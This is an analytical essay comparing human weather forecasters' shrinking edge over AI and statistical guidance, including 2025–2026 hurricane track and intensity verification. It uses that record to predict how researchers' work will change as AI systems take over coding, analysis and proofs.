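Few forecasts get as much human attention as those for hurricanes. Every six hours while a storm lasts, the National Hurricane Center predicts its position and strongest winds for eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the center's staff reconstruct where each storm went and how strong it was, and compare every forecast with the result.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the scores for 2025, the first season in which the center used AI weather models in its live operations. A global model that starts from noon data finishes after the center has issued its noon forecast, so Cangialosi and colleagues used the model's previous run and shifted it to pass through the storm's current position. In principle, a forecaster could have issued any of these guidance forecasts unchanged, although output from some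 AI models did not always arrive on time.

Two days ahead, the official Atlantic track forecasts in their comparison missed by 49.2 nautical miles on average. The added accuracy formula gives very different results depending on which guidance supplies the baseline:

| Baseline, Atlantic tracks two days ahead, 2025 | Average error (nautical miles) | Added accuracy of the official forecast |
|---|---|---|
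| CLIPER (past storms and present motion only) | 191.0 | 74% |
| Main American model | 78.9 | 38% |
| Main European model | 65.2 | 25% |
| HCCA (a blend of models, corrected for past errors) | 52.5 | 6% |
| Google DeepMind's AI weather model | 41.4 | −19% |

All the rows use the same 135 forecasts, but someone could quote the second row to argue that hurricane forecasters are indispensable or the last row to argue for replacing them.

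Cangialosi and colleagues write that the DeepMind model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. "Slightly" is accurate at 12 hours, where the model's average error was 4 per cent smaller. But from 24 to 72 hours its error was 15 to 18 per cent smaller, which is a big difference in this field. At four days the two were almost level, and at five days the official forecast was about 3 per cent better.

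A single Atlantic season is a small sample. The comparison leaves out the first two storms, because the model was not yet available, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the 135 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. But the DeepMind model also beat the official track forecasts at longer range in the eastern Pacific, in a year when the official forecasts there set accuracy records at one to five days ahead. Its errors were 6 per cent smaller than the official ones at two days, 14 per cent at three, 27 per cent at four and 22 per cent at five. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, the European weather centre's AI model also had smaller track errors than the official forecast across the two basins.

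Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that the company's model gives an extra day of warning. The gain over the official forecasts of 2025 was somewhat smaller. In the Atlantic, the model's two-day track forecast was about as accurate as the official 36-hour forecast. In the eastern Pacific, its four-day forecast had an average error of 56.7 nautical miles, close to the official three-day forecast's 52.6.

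Forecasters had lost their lead over the best guidance before the DeepMind model arrived. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, official Atlantic track forecasts were about as accurate as the best blends of conventional models. They were much less accurate than the DeepMind model, which was a new kind of guidance.

The forecasters could see the DeepMind model's forecast but did not simply issue it as their own. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the center began using the model in its official forecasts that same year. Caution was reasonable because the forecasters had no earlier season to judge it by. The center also accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady from one issue to the next, so poor judgement explains at most part of the shortfall.

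Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives scores up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. The DeepMind model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30 per cent at five days. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in mid-October.

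By then Isaias had struck the Florida panhandle. Meszaros reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model forecast landfall in the western panhandle from the start. The DeepMind model also forecast the time of landfall to within a few hours three days in advance, whereas the conventional ensembles put it a day or more too late. These comparisons show how much a forecaster's accuracy could depend on which guidance to trust, though they measure the accuracy of the models and not of the forecasters.

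Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026. *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), from NOAA, the NWS's parent agency, reports ten named storms in the Atlantic, against an average of 14. The eastern Pacific had 20, ten of them hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). The combined scores for 2026 are therefore based mostly on Pacific storms, and they are preliminary. The center's report on the 2025 season is dated 30 March 2026, so full figures for 2026 will probably not appear until the spring of 2027.

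### Hurricane intensity

Forecasters did better against the model on intensity, the speed of a storm's strongest winds. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official intensity forecast and the DeepMind model were about equally accurate. The official error was smaller at 12 hours (6.1 knots against 7.1), barely smaller at 24 and 96 hours, and about 7 per cent smaller at 120 hours. The model was 4 to 6 per cent better from 36 to 60 hours, and the two were equal at 72 hours. The model therefore beat the official forecast at three of the eight forecast periods in the center's table, although Local 10 reports that it did so at most of them.

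In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast's errors were 7 to 21 per cent smaller than the DeepMind model's, depending on the range. HCCA and another corrected blend did better than the DeepMind model there. They were roughly level with the forecasters, and each beat them at some ranges. In 2026 HCCA moved ahead. Using Franklin's figures up to early September, Lowry says the DeepMind model was keeping pace with the official intensity forecast while HCCA was having a "banner year".

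Forecasters had their clearest lead over the guidance in predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. This is one of the center's hardest problems and among the most dangerous, since a storm can become a major hurricane shortly before it reaches land. Cangialosi and colleagues scored these forecasts for 2023 to 2025 by dividing the number of correct predictions of rapid intensification by the number of times it was forecast, occurred, or both. Like the threat score for rain, this measure penalizes both misses and false alarms. In both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts scored higher than the guidance available at the time and correctly predicted more of the events.

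When Cangialosi and colleagues looked instead at the size of the intensity errors in such cases, the official forecasts beat the models at nearly every range in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the best up to 36 hours. Some blends and specialized hurricane models did better at longer ranges, but the samples were small.

This may have several causes. An AI model that learns from a coarse record of past weather tends to forecast hurricanes as too weak, because the record smooths out the most violent winds near the centre. Local 10 says this is a large part of why the European AI model had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity in 2025, despite its excellent track forecasts. The DeepMind model avoids the problem by also training on the recorded intensities of past hurricanes. It still starts each forecast from a global analysis of the atmosphere,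 while a forecaster in Miami may have fresh measurements from an aircraft inside the storm. This difference in data would fit the pattern at 12 hours, where the forecasters' lead over the model was clearest in the Atlantic, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

It is uncertain how long the forecasters' lead will last. Most of the rapid intensification record comes from before the DeepMind model was available. Local 10 reports that in 2025 the DeepMind ensemble was the best of several systems at estimating the probability of rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but did poorly at shorter range. Those scores compare it only with other systems, so they don't show whether it would have beaten the forecasters.

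### Whether the decline lasted for decades

No data series compares official forecasts since 1966 with the best machine forecast available on each day, which would settle premise 1. The NWS instead compared its forecasts with whichever guidance was official at the time. The other studies cover different quantities over shorter periods, so the results can't be joined into a single curve.

Forecasters' lead over raw models did not decline over the decades. The Maryland forecasters' lead on heavy rain held for 20 years while the models improved greatly, and their lead over the European model grew. Forecasters' lead over MOS did decline for lows and for the chance of rain, but not for highs a day or two ahead, at least up to 2004. For highs later in the week, the lead fell over 30 years and had partly recovered by 2012. The size of that fall is uncertain because the baseline changed in the middle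 of the record.

The claim is most nearly right when forecasters are compared with the best guidance of the day, and by that comparison the change looks more stepwise than gradual. In the 1980s, when MOS was the standard guidance, the best mixture of forecasters and MOS at six local offices still gave forecasters about twice the weight of MOS. By 2012 a corrected ensemble matched them on rain and beat them on temperature five to seven days ahead. In 2025 an AI weather model beat them on hurricane tracks by a margin that no conventional blend had managed. At each step the forecasters' own accuracy was at or near its highest level yet. They fell behind because new systems did part of their work, such as weighing one model against another, or did something they could not do at all.

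Premise 1 therefore needs rewording. Forecasters improved on their guidance as long as it came from a single model or contained uncorrected errors. When compared with the best forecast a machine could make without them, their forecasts were about as accurate or less accurate. The exceptions are the extreme heat of one Australian summer, faults in the data behind the guidance, and the rapid strengthening of hurricanes. In each of these, forecasters seem to have had information that the machine lacked or to have met conditions that it handled badly. The corrected ensemble did as well as forecasters at predicting three inches of rain in a day, which is also severe weather, so severity alone does not explain the exceptions.

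## What forecasters did as their added accuracy shrank

By 2012 the NWS could probably have issued the best available rain and temperature guidance unchanged and lost little or no accuracy. Forecasters' work did change, but their shrinking margin over the guidance was only one of the reasons. This qualifies premise 2 of the argument, which is that the work changed because the margin shrank.

### From drawing maps to advising users

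Map-editing software at first gave forecasters more work. After the NWS installed it in its 122 local offices in the early 2000s, each office had to fill in maps of temperature, wind, rain and other quantities for up to a week ahead. *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) recounts that the offices started from different models and wrote their own editing tools. When the NWS joined the maps into a national one, the forecast jumped at the boundaries between offices. In 2008 the service's 38-office central region set up a team of managers and union representatives to deal with this, and the team introduced a shared process for days four to seven.

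Managers in the New South Wales office of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology worried that mapping seven days of weather was too much work. In 2012 meteorologists there wrote a program that turned a blend of models into a complete draft forecast for days five to seven. Forecasters ran the program and changed the draft only if the likely effect on the community justified the change. In 2018 and 2019 the bureau made this method standard nationwide for days three to seven. Forecasters now record when and why they intervene so that the bureau can improve the guidance.

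In both countries the first complaint was not about accuracy, but whether the remedy was acceptable depended on it. The New South Wales office adopted its program after a comparison suggested that the longer-range forecasts would not obviously get worse. From 2015 the bureau scored the unedited drafts and found them about as good as the official forecasts. The American team drew on a 2005 study by Clifford Mass and Jeff Baars, which Stuart and colleagues cited in 2022 as a sign that automated forecasts may surpass human skill. Because forecasters were no longer well ahead of the guidance, the services could easily choose tidier maps and lighter workloads without giving up much accuracy.

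David Novak, who led the study of the national centre in Maryland, called the evidence on human editing "decidedly mixed" in *Trends in the Evolving Role of the Forecaster* (2017). He wrote that, given this evidence, the profession was converging on two jobs for forecasters. They would intervene in high-impact or uncertain weather, and they would provide decision support, which means helping emergency managers and other users act on a forecast.

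The Albany office's briefing before a snowstorm in December 2019 is an example of decision support. For each place, it gave the most likely snowfall, a low figure labelled "expect at least this much" and a high figure labelled "worst case scenario". The forecast put the chance of exceeding the low figure at 90 per cent and the chance of exceeding the high figure at 10 per cent. A road manager could plan normal ploughing shifts around the low figure and use the high one to decide whether to put extra crews on call. Computers supplied much of this too. Forecasters settled on an amount of snow, adjusted the computer's probabilities with software tools, and explained the result.

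Some forecasters disliked the change. Just and Foley report that forecasters felt "automated out of a job", and that for some, giving up editing felt like giving up what had drawn them to the weather. They reply that the growth of decision support makes the need for forecasters "higher than ever". They give no staffing figures to support this, and each worked for one of the two services making the change.

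The British weather service, the Met Office, is moving the same way. Ramsdale's *Towards a Future Forecast Process* describes research on software that would learn from past severe weather warnings and point meteorologists to particular hazards, which would free them from producing routine forecasts. Some Met Office meteorologists already work alongside air traffic controllers, highway managers and the armed forces.

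Training changed more slowly. In 2022 Stuart and colleagues noted that the US government's requirements for hiring meteorologists were 30 years old. They wanted students to learn programming, probability, AI methods and communication, and suggested that decision support might become the forecaster's most important role. But some communication was already becoming automated. The National Hurricane Center, for instance, was developing software to translate its bulletins into Spanish, although regional differences in Spanish made this difficult.

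### Jobs, automation and budget cuts

Employment is a poor test of premise 2, which is about the work forecasters do rather than how many there are. Official US statistics don't help much either, because they combine forecasters with researchers and consultants in one category, atmospheric and space scientists. The total could stay steady even if forecasters' work changed completely.

The timing of job losses is more informative. The NWS lost about 15 per cent of its staff to federal cuts in 2025, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026). NOAA as a whole shrank by nearly 20 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026), which cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. By then, forecasters' lead over the best guidance had been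 small or absent for more than a decade, and nothing in the accuracy record changed abruptly enough to explain the loss of so many NWS staff within a year.

The way people left does not suggest that automation was the cause, although the hurricane center began using AI weather models in the same year. Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, reports that NOAA fired or bought out more than 1,000 people, including dozens of senior NWS meteorologists. The Miami Herald reports that the younger scientists among those who left lost their jobs because they were still on probation. The people who took buyouts or were on probation were not necessarily those whose forecasts added least. Fortune (2025) traces the cuts to a decade-long Republican effort to dismantle NOAA and privatize many of its duties. Brookings' *How politics is weakening America's weather service*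 (2025) supports using AI to modernize the service, but argues that the cuts undermined the research this would require.

The government then allowed the NWS to refill 450 posts, and the agency had filled about 80 by the end of the 2025 hurricane season, according to UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's advisory service. By the following summer it was hiring hundreds of entry-level staff. This suggests that the NWS still needed people, although Dineen also mentions a public outcry, which may have influenced the hiring as much.

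Some of the missing staff had helped produce the guidance itself. In April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after an afternoon forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. Dineen reports that missed or late weather balloon launches in the region that morning, possibly caused by staff shortages, could have contributed to the failed forecast. An NWS spokesperson answered critics of the cuts by saying that the models' performance showed "no evidence of degradation". One failed forecast is not enough to show whether the cuts made the models worse, but the models use balloon readings, so cutting staff can make the guidance less accurate as well as leave fewer people to correct it.

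Automation and budget cuts are hard to separate in the case of a small group of NWS meteorologists who work in the air traffic control centres of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An agreement between the two agencies set their number at 81. According to FLYING's *FAA facing critical shortage of meteorologists*, hiring freezes and budget cuts had reduced it to 69 by June 2025, and the FAA planned a new target of 64. Government Executive (2025) quotes the FAA's reason, "advances in technology that create efficiencies in meteorology", which the agency gave after the posts were already empty. The reason would be more convincing if scores showed that 64 people with new tools served controllers as well as 81 had done. GAO advised identifying the risks of the existing shortage and dealing with them.

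### What forecasters supplied besides accuracy

A hurricane forecast that swings back and forth is hard to act on, even if its average error is small. Suppose new guidance moves a storm's expected landfall 100 miles west, and six hours later the next run moves it back. A forecaster who follows the guidance halfway each time shifts the official landfall 50 miles west and then 25 miles back east, so fewer towns start preparing and then stop. But when the first shift is correct, the official forecast is 50 miles off until the next one is issued.

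The National Hurricane Center has lost little accuracy by keeping its forecasts steady, at least by comparison with conventional guidance. Cangialosi and colleagues compared how much track forecasts four and five days ahead changed from one issue to the next in the 2023 to 2025 seasons. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts were steadier than three leading global models and two blends, and at least as accurate as any of them. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were also the steadiest, but one blend had "comparable or slightly lower errors". In 2025 alone, the official four-day forecast in the eastern Pacific was more accurate than that blend, with an average error of 77.8 nautical miles compared with 91.4.

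The comparison leaves out Google DeepMind's model, which was well ahead of the official forecasts at this range in the eastern Pacific. Nobody yet knows how much of that gap the forecasters accepted to keep their forecasts steady. Automated forecasts can be steady too. When Australia's bureau scored how often its forecasts flipped from one issue to the next, the blended guidance was in many cases more stable than the official forecast. A program could also move only partway toward new guidance, as the forecaster in the example does.

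Explanation may be harder to replace. Just and Foley report that some forecasters prefer to present one detailed course of events, with a physical reason for it, because averaging models blurs such details. For example, if one model predicts two hours of heavy rain at noon and another predicts it at six, their average is lighter rain at both times, which neither model predicts. In BBC News' *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?*, the Met Office meteorologist Aidan McGivern says people want a presenter they trust, "someone who can take all the data and explain it". That is plausible, though he is not a neutral judge.

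The Met Office has measured public trust in AI and physics-based forecasts, but not in forecasters. Its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes a survey of more than 6,000 adults, published in 2026. About 80 per cent said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, and about 40 per cent said the same of AI forecasts. Computers produce both, so the result doesn't show how much a human forecaster adds to people's confidence. Most respondents had also never knowingly used an AI forecast. About a fifth did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1 per cent for physics-based ones, according to *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. The gap could therefore close as people gain experience of AI forecasts, whether or not a forecaster checks them.

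Forecasters also take responsibility for the result. Participants in the 2004 forum thought a good forecaster should accept accountability for mistakes, and an emergency manager can call a forecaster and ask how sure the office is. But formal responsibility belongs to institutions. When FAA officials described the shortage of aviation meteorologists as an internal matter for the NWS's parent department, GAO replied that the FAA was "ultimately and statutorily responsible" for airspace safety.

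The law that sets accuracy targets for hurricane forecasts does not require human judgement either. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, the hurricane center's 2025 target for Atlantic track forecasts two days ahead was an average error of 52 nautical miles, which it narrowly missed with 53.4. On the 135 forecasts that allow a comparison, the DeepMind model's average error was 41.4. The target applies to the official forecast however the center produces it, so the center would probably have met it by issuing the model's track unchanged, though it would still have been responsible for the forecast.

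### Whether forecasters lost their skill

In 1977 Leonard Snellman, an NWS scientist, called the passive acceptance of guidance "meteorological cancer". In 2003 the meteorologist Lance Bosart warned that forecasters would gradually lose the skill of knowing when to override the guidance. To override it well, a forecaster has to notice that it is wrong and have a better forecast to replace it. Forecasters learn to do this by making their own forecasts and checking them against the weather. As guidance improves, they have less reason to make their own forecasts and see fewer failures to learn from, so they may no longer recognize a serious failure when it comes.

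Many forecasters shared the worry that relying on models would limit their skill. In 2006, Stuart and colleagues wrote that forecasters who work mainly from model output and focus on keeping up with the software do not develop their skills as others do. By 2022, newer models had added a different hazard, because their simulated radar images looked so much like real ones that a forecaster could accept them as fact.

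The best test would compare forecasters who regularly make their own forecasts with similar colleagues who do not, on days when the guidance fails. Weather services' scores are less direct evidence, but they do not show a general collapse in skill. In Maryland, forecasters' lead over MOS had partly recovered by 2012, 35 years after Snellman's warning. Better inputs probably explain most of that recovery, so it shows that forecasters could still choose well among models, but it is little evidence of whether they could forecast without them.

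Australia's "Black Summer" of 2019–20 is stronger evidence against a rapid loss of skill. The bureau's forecasters had largely stopped changing the automated temperatures, yet their forecasts for the hottest days were better than the automated ones by about a day of lead time. But the national procedures that limited their editing dated only from 2018 and 2019. Most of these forecasters had presumably learned to forecast while they were still editing every day, and a skill built over years could easily survive a few seasons of less practice. Practice also seems to help only when people find out how accurate they were, and the Northern Territory's forecasters had no scores to learn from in 2016.

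If the skill does waste away, the loss may therefore appear only when people who learned under the old system retire. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Through Turbulence*, an essay on early careers in weather and climate science, raise the related worry that AI may take over the routine forecasting, first-pass analysis and quality control that beginners have traditionally done. They fear that the field will grow at the senior end while "the first rung on the ladder thins". They expect that people will still judge whether a result makes physical sense and notice when a model is confidently wrong. But beginners used to learn that judgement partly by doing the routine work. They call generative AI "useful for shipping but corrosive for learning", because it can produce a working solution before the user has understood the problem.

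The essay has no employment figures to support this forecast about careers. The NWS was hiring hundreds of beginners in 2026, although this was to replace people it had just lost. Those recruits will have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. Victor Proton, who took a buyout after 28 years at the service, told the Miami Herald that the cuts had removed both the youngest and the most experienced staff. If the new forecasters turn out to be worse at overriding the guidance, it will be hard to tell whether automation or the loss of experienced colleagues is the cause.

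### Why weather services kept forecasters

Weather services may have kept forecasters because they were useful, or because law, liability and habit protected them. Comparing the American and Australian reforms gives some idea of how much that protection mattered. In the NWS's central region, a council of managers and union representatives had to approve each change before a trial and again before every office adopted it. Australian unions took little part in such details, and the bureau established a common national process sooner. Just and Foley also say that Australian staff felt less engaged with the result. Union involvement may have slowed the change in American forecasters' duties without preventing it.

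Such protection can also disappear quickly. The agreement that set the number of aviation meteorologists at 81 was about to expire when GAO published *Aviation Meteorologists* (2025). On the same day, The Spokesman-Review reports, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at cancelling the weather service union's bargaining agreement. NWS leaders reported that some offices lacked round-the-clock coverage in 2025, and *2026 Report to the United States Congress* (2026) describes NOAA staff doing two or even three people's work. These shortages are evidence that the service needed staff and was not employing forecasters only because rules required it, though it did not necessarily need them to revise temperatures.

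Private companies offer a cleaner comparison because civil-service rules do not bind them. The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, kept its forecasters but had them handle much less. Stuart and colleagues describe a system in which a forecaster draws a shape on a map and attaches an instruction, which the software applies whenever someone requests a forecast for that area. The company evidently thought occasional human corrections were worth paying for, even though its forecasters no longer wrote each forecast. The public services reached a similar arrangement, which suggests that forecasters' new role owed more to their usefulness than to legal protection.

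The case is weaker for decision support, because its benefits are much harder to measure than the accuracy of a temperature forecast. In 2006 Stuart and colleagues wrote that little was known about how the public used forecasts, and suggested a survey like those that measure television audiences. The Met Office now surveys people after severe weather. After its red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, it found that 96 per cent of people in the area knew of the warning and 97 per cent of those had acted on it. But these results reflect the whole warning system, from the models to the broadcasts. The Met Office would need to know what people would have done with an automated warning to isolate the forecasters' contribution.

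## What the forecasting record predicts for researchers

If research resembles forecasting in the ways that mattered, the forecasting record leads to five predictions about researchers. What researchers did in 2025 and 2026 provides a first check on them. How much to trust each prediction depends on how well the two jobs match at each stage.

### Matching research to forecasting

| Stage of research | Nearest stage of forecasting | Fit |
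|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A weather service decides what to forecast, for where and how far ahead | Poor. The service's choice lasts for years, while a researcher chooses again with every project |
| Designing experiments | Engineers and modellers decide what to observe and which models to run | Poor. A forecaster works with whatever data arrive |
| Coding | Programmers build the model and statisticians fit the MOS equations | Fair. The tasks are alike, but forecasters did little of this work |
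| Analysing results | The forecaster weighs the guidance against satellite pictures and other evidence | Good |
| Writing | The forecaster writes text or fills in maps | Good for routine reports, poor where an author works out the argument by writing it |
| Reviewing | The forecaster checks the guidance, and verification later scores it | Fair. Reviewers often have only their own judgement to go on |
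| Deciding what to do with results | Decision support | Fair. Forecasters advise other people, while researchers often decide the next step themselves |

The forecasting record is most informative about analysis and writing, which forecasters did themselves until computers took over much of the work. Forecasters on shift did not choose research questions or design experiments, so the record is least informative about those tasks.

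These seven stages are also very broad. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. On that scale, the work of a forecaster who redraws a map from several models is about a 2 or 3, and the work of the Australian forecasters who approve an automated draft and change it only for a good reason is a 4. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are subjective and that some tasks may disappear instead of being automated. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos to each other.

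### Quality follows the machine's

For 20 years, the Maryland forecasters' rain scores rose and fell with those of the models they worked from. If research follows the same pattern, the quality of a group's results will come to depend mainly on which AI system it uses, and each new model will improve the work of strong and weak groups alike. If the best groups kept their full lead over weaker groups using the same system, that would be evidence against this prediction.

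On narrow tasks, the model already matters more than the person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which each new model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

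Mathematics offers a less clear example. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that dates from the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, and Aaronson (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*) writes that the two seem to use similar techniques. Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Anthropic's models (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The most likely reason that two companies released proofs of such an old conjecture on the same day is that their models had become good enough at about the same time. But OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published it in response to Anthropic's, so the release dates are only weak evidence of this.

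These examples compare models, but the prediction is about groups of people. Testing it would require following strong and weak groups through several changes of model.

### Routine edits stop helping

Forecasters often made small changes to the temperatures produced by model output statistics (MOS), but these changes reduced the error by only about 5 per cent, and by 2019 Australian forecasters were issuing most automated temperatures unchanged. If research follows the same pattern, researchers' small corrections to an AI system's code, statistics or prose will on average stop improving them. This prediction would be wrong if, as the models improved, experts in blind comparisons continued to prefer the edited versions by the same margin.

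Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These figures fit the prediction, but people also correct a machine less when they stop checking it closely. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so a session would count as a success if both the user and that copy missed an error.

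Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with its researchers' more directly. It took 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person or the model had proposed the better step. It preferred the model's step 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor choice, so the 64 per cent does not show that Claude has better judgement in general, just as comparing MOS with forecasters only on days when the forecasters had done badly would not show that MOS was better overall. The improvement between the two models is more informative, since both faced the same moments.

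People still make large changes to some AI work. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) is a mathematics paper about how many separate trees, each linking every point of a network, can fit into that network. An earlier version guaranteed slightly fewer than k trees. According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested that all k were possible and proposed an approach, and the mathematicians then developed a proof with a "substantially different structure". It is unclear whether the AI's approach would have worked as well.

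Scientists outside the AI companies seem to choose where to intervene in AI output, as Australia's forecasters do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. However, the messages do not show whether a scientist rewrote ChatGPT's answer in a separate document, and the study does not measure whether the follow-ups improved the result.

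### The edge lies in rare, costly or badly sampled cases

Forecasters kept an advantage over good computer guidance in extreme heat, when hurricanes strengthened rapidly, and where wind gauges had given misleading data. Researchers should likewise keep a technical advantage where mistakes have serious consequences and the AI system has seen few similar cases or has poor data. For example, a chemist may know that one instrument reads too high on humid days, although nobody has written this down. The prediction would be wrong if careful scoring showed that researchers' overrides of the AI system helped just as much on ordinary work, or no longer helped even in cases like the chemist's.

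Some of Anthropic's staff described this kind of advantage in August 2025, when the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). One said that Claude lacked much of what they knew about how their team's code worked, and that doing a task was often quicker than explaining all this. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and said it took experience to recognize it as a problem.

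By November 2026 the models were much stronger but still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). These results leave plenty for people to do, but they support the prediction only loosely, because a coding task can be hard without being rare.

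One of Anthropic's examples counts against the prediction as worded. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an unusual and expensive failure. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic chose to publish this success, but it still shows that Claude could find a rare fault when everything needed to find it was on machines it could examine and test. Weather forecasters also had no advantage over the best guidance in predicting extreme rain. The human role is probably safer where information is missing or misleading than where problems are just rare or high-stakes.

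### Work moves to aims, explanation and responsibility

As editing forecasts mattered less, forecasters spent more time explaining them and advising emergency managers. This precedent suggests that researchers will spend more of their time choosing aims, explaining results and taking responsibility for them. This prediction would be wrong if researchers still spent most of their time on coding and analysis, or if AI systems took over the other duties just as quickly.

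The clearest example comes from theoretical computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, such as the length of cable needed to join a group of towns. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that always finds this tree in time proportional to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. A method that used random choices had already reached that speed, and the best method without them was slower by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which removed that factor.

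They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the result carefully, then simplify and clarify it. Aaronson quotes this statement and adds that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem. Three experts did roughly what a forecaster does when the guidance is good, which is to check it and put it into a form that others can use. The problem had been famous for decades, so choosing it required no special insight. Their account is more modest than it needed to be, which makes it more credible than a company's description of its own product.

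The AI companies describe a similar change among their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says its researchers run several coding agents at once, while people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. In a 2025 survey of Anthropic staff, one employee estimated that at least 70 per cent of their work was now reviewing and revising code. Another expected to be accountable for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". The respondents were not anonymous and worked for the company that makes Claude, so they may have made the change sound better than it was.

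Explanation may not remain human work for long, though. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost*, another paper on algorithms from November 2026, credits OpenAI's models with helping to develop some of the proofs and with drafting and exposition. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, almost no human yet understood any of the proofs, and a race to understand them had begun. Moshkovitz found one paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She picked out two claims that needed explaining and asked OpenAI's model to state them clearly, and it assembled a statement from passages scattered through the paper.

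Scientists also use AI to help choose their aims. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring possible directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a summary of the study, reports that 68 per cent of the scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

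Responsibility is the part of the work that people have given up least. The mathematicians who found a new proof of the trees theorem state that they are responsible for the final results, and they also used ChatGPT to help check them. As with hurricane forecasts, people can be responsible for a result they did not produce.

### Jobs last longer, but beginners lose their training

The number of forecasters did not fall at the same rate as the accuracy they added. The NWS's large staff losses came from budget cuts, long after most of forecasters' lead over the best guidance had disappeared. If research follows the same pattern, jobs will fall more slowly than researchers' measured contribution. This prediction would be wrong if laboratories cut research staff at least as fast as that contribution shrank, for reasons other than lack of money.

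So far, the evidence on jobs is mostly opinion. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put researchers out of work, although their jobs will change radically. Lemire (2026) expects smaller teams to win in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*. Farming is a less comforting precedent than forecasting, because machinery replaced most farm workers even though people still run farms. Anthropic says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. That could mean 900 fewer jobs or ten times as much research, depending on how much research anyone will pay for. Weather services didn't face this choice, because each place needs only one official forecast.

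The second half of the prediction is that automation will remove the work that beginners learn from. In forecasting, beginners learned to recognize a bad forecast by doing the routine work that computers later took over. Research trains people the same way. New staff at Anthropic typically start with tasks someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button, and only later decide which problems deserve attention. Claude is best at well-specified tasks, so it takes over this entry-level work first.

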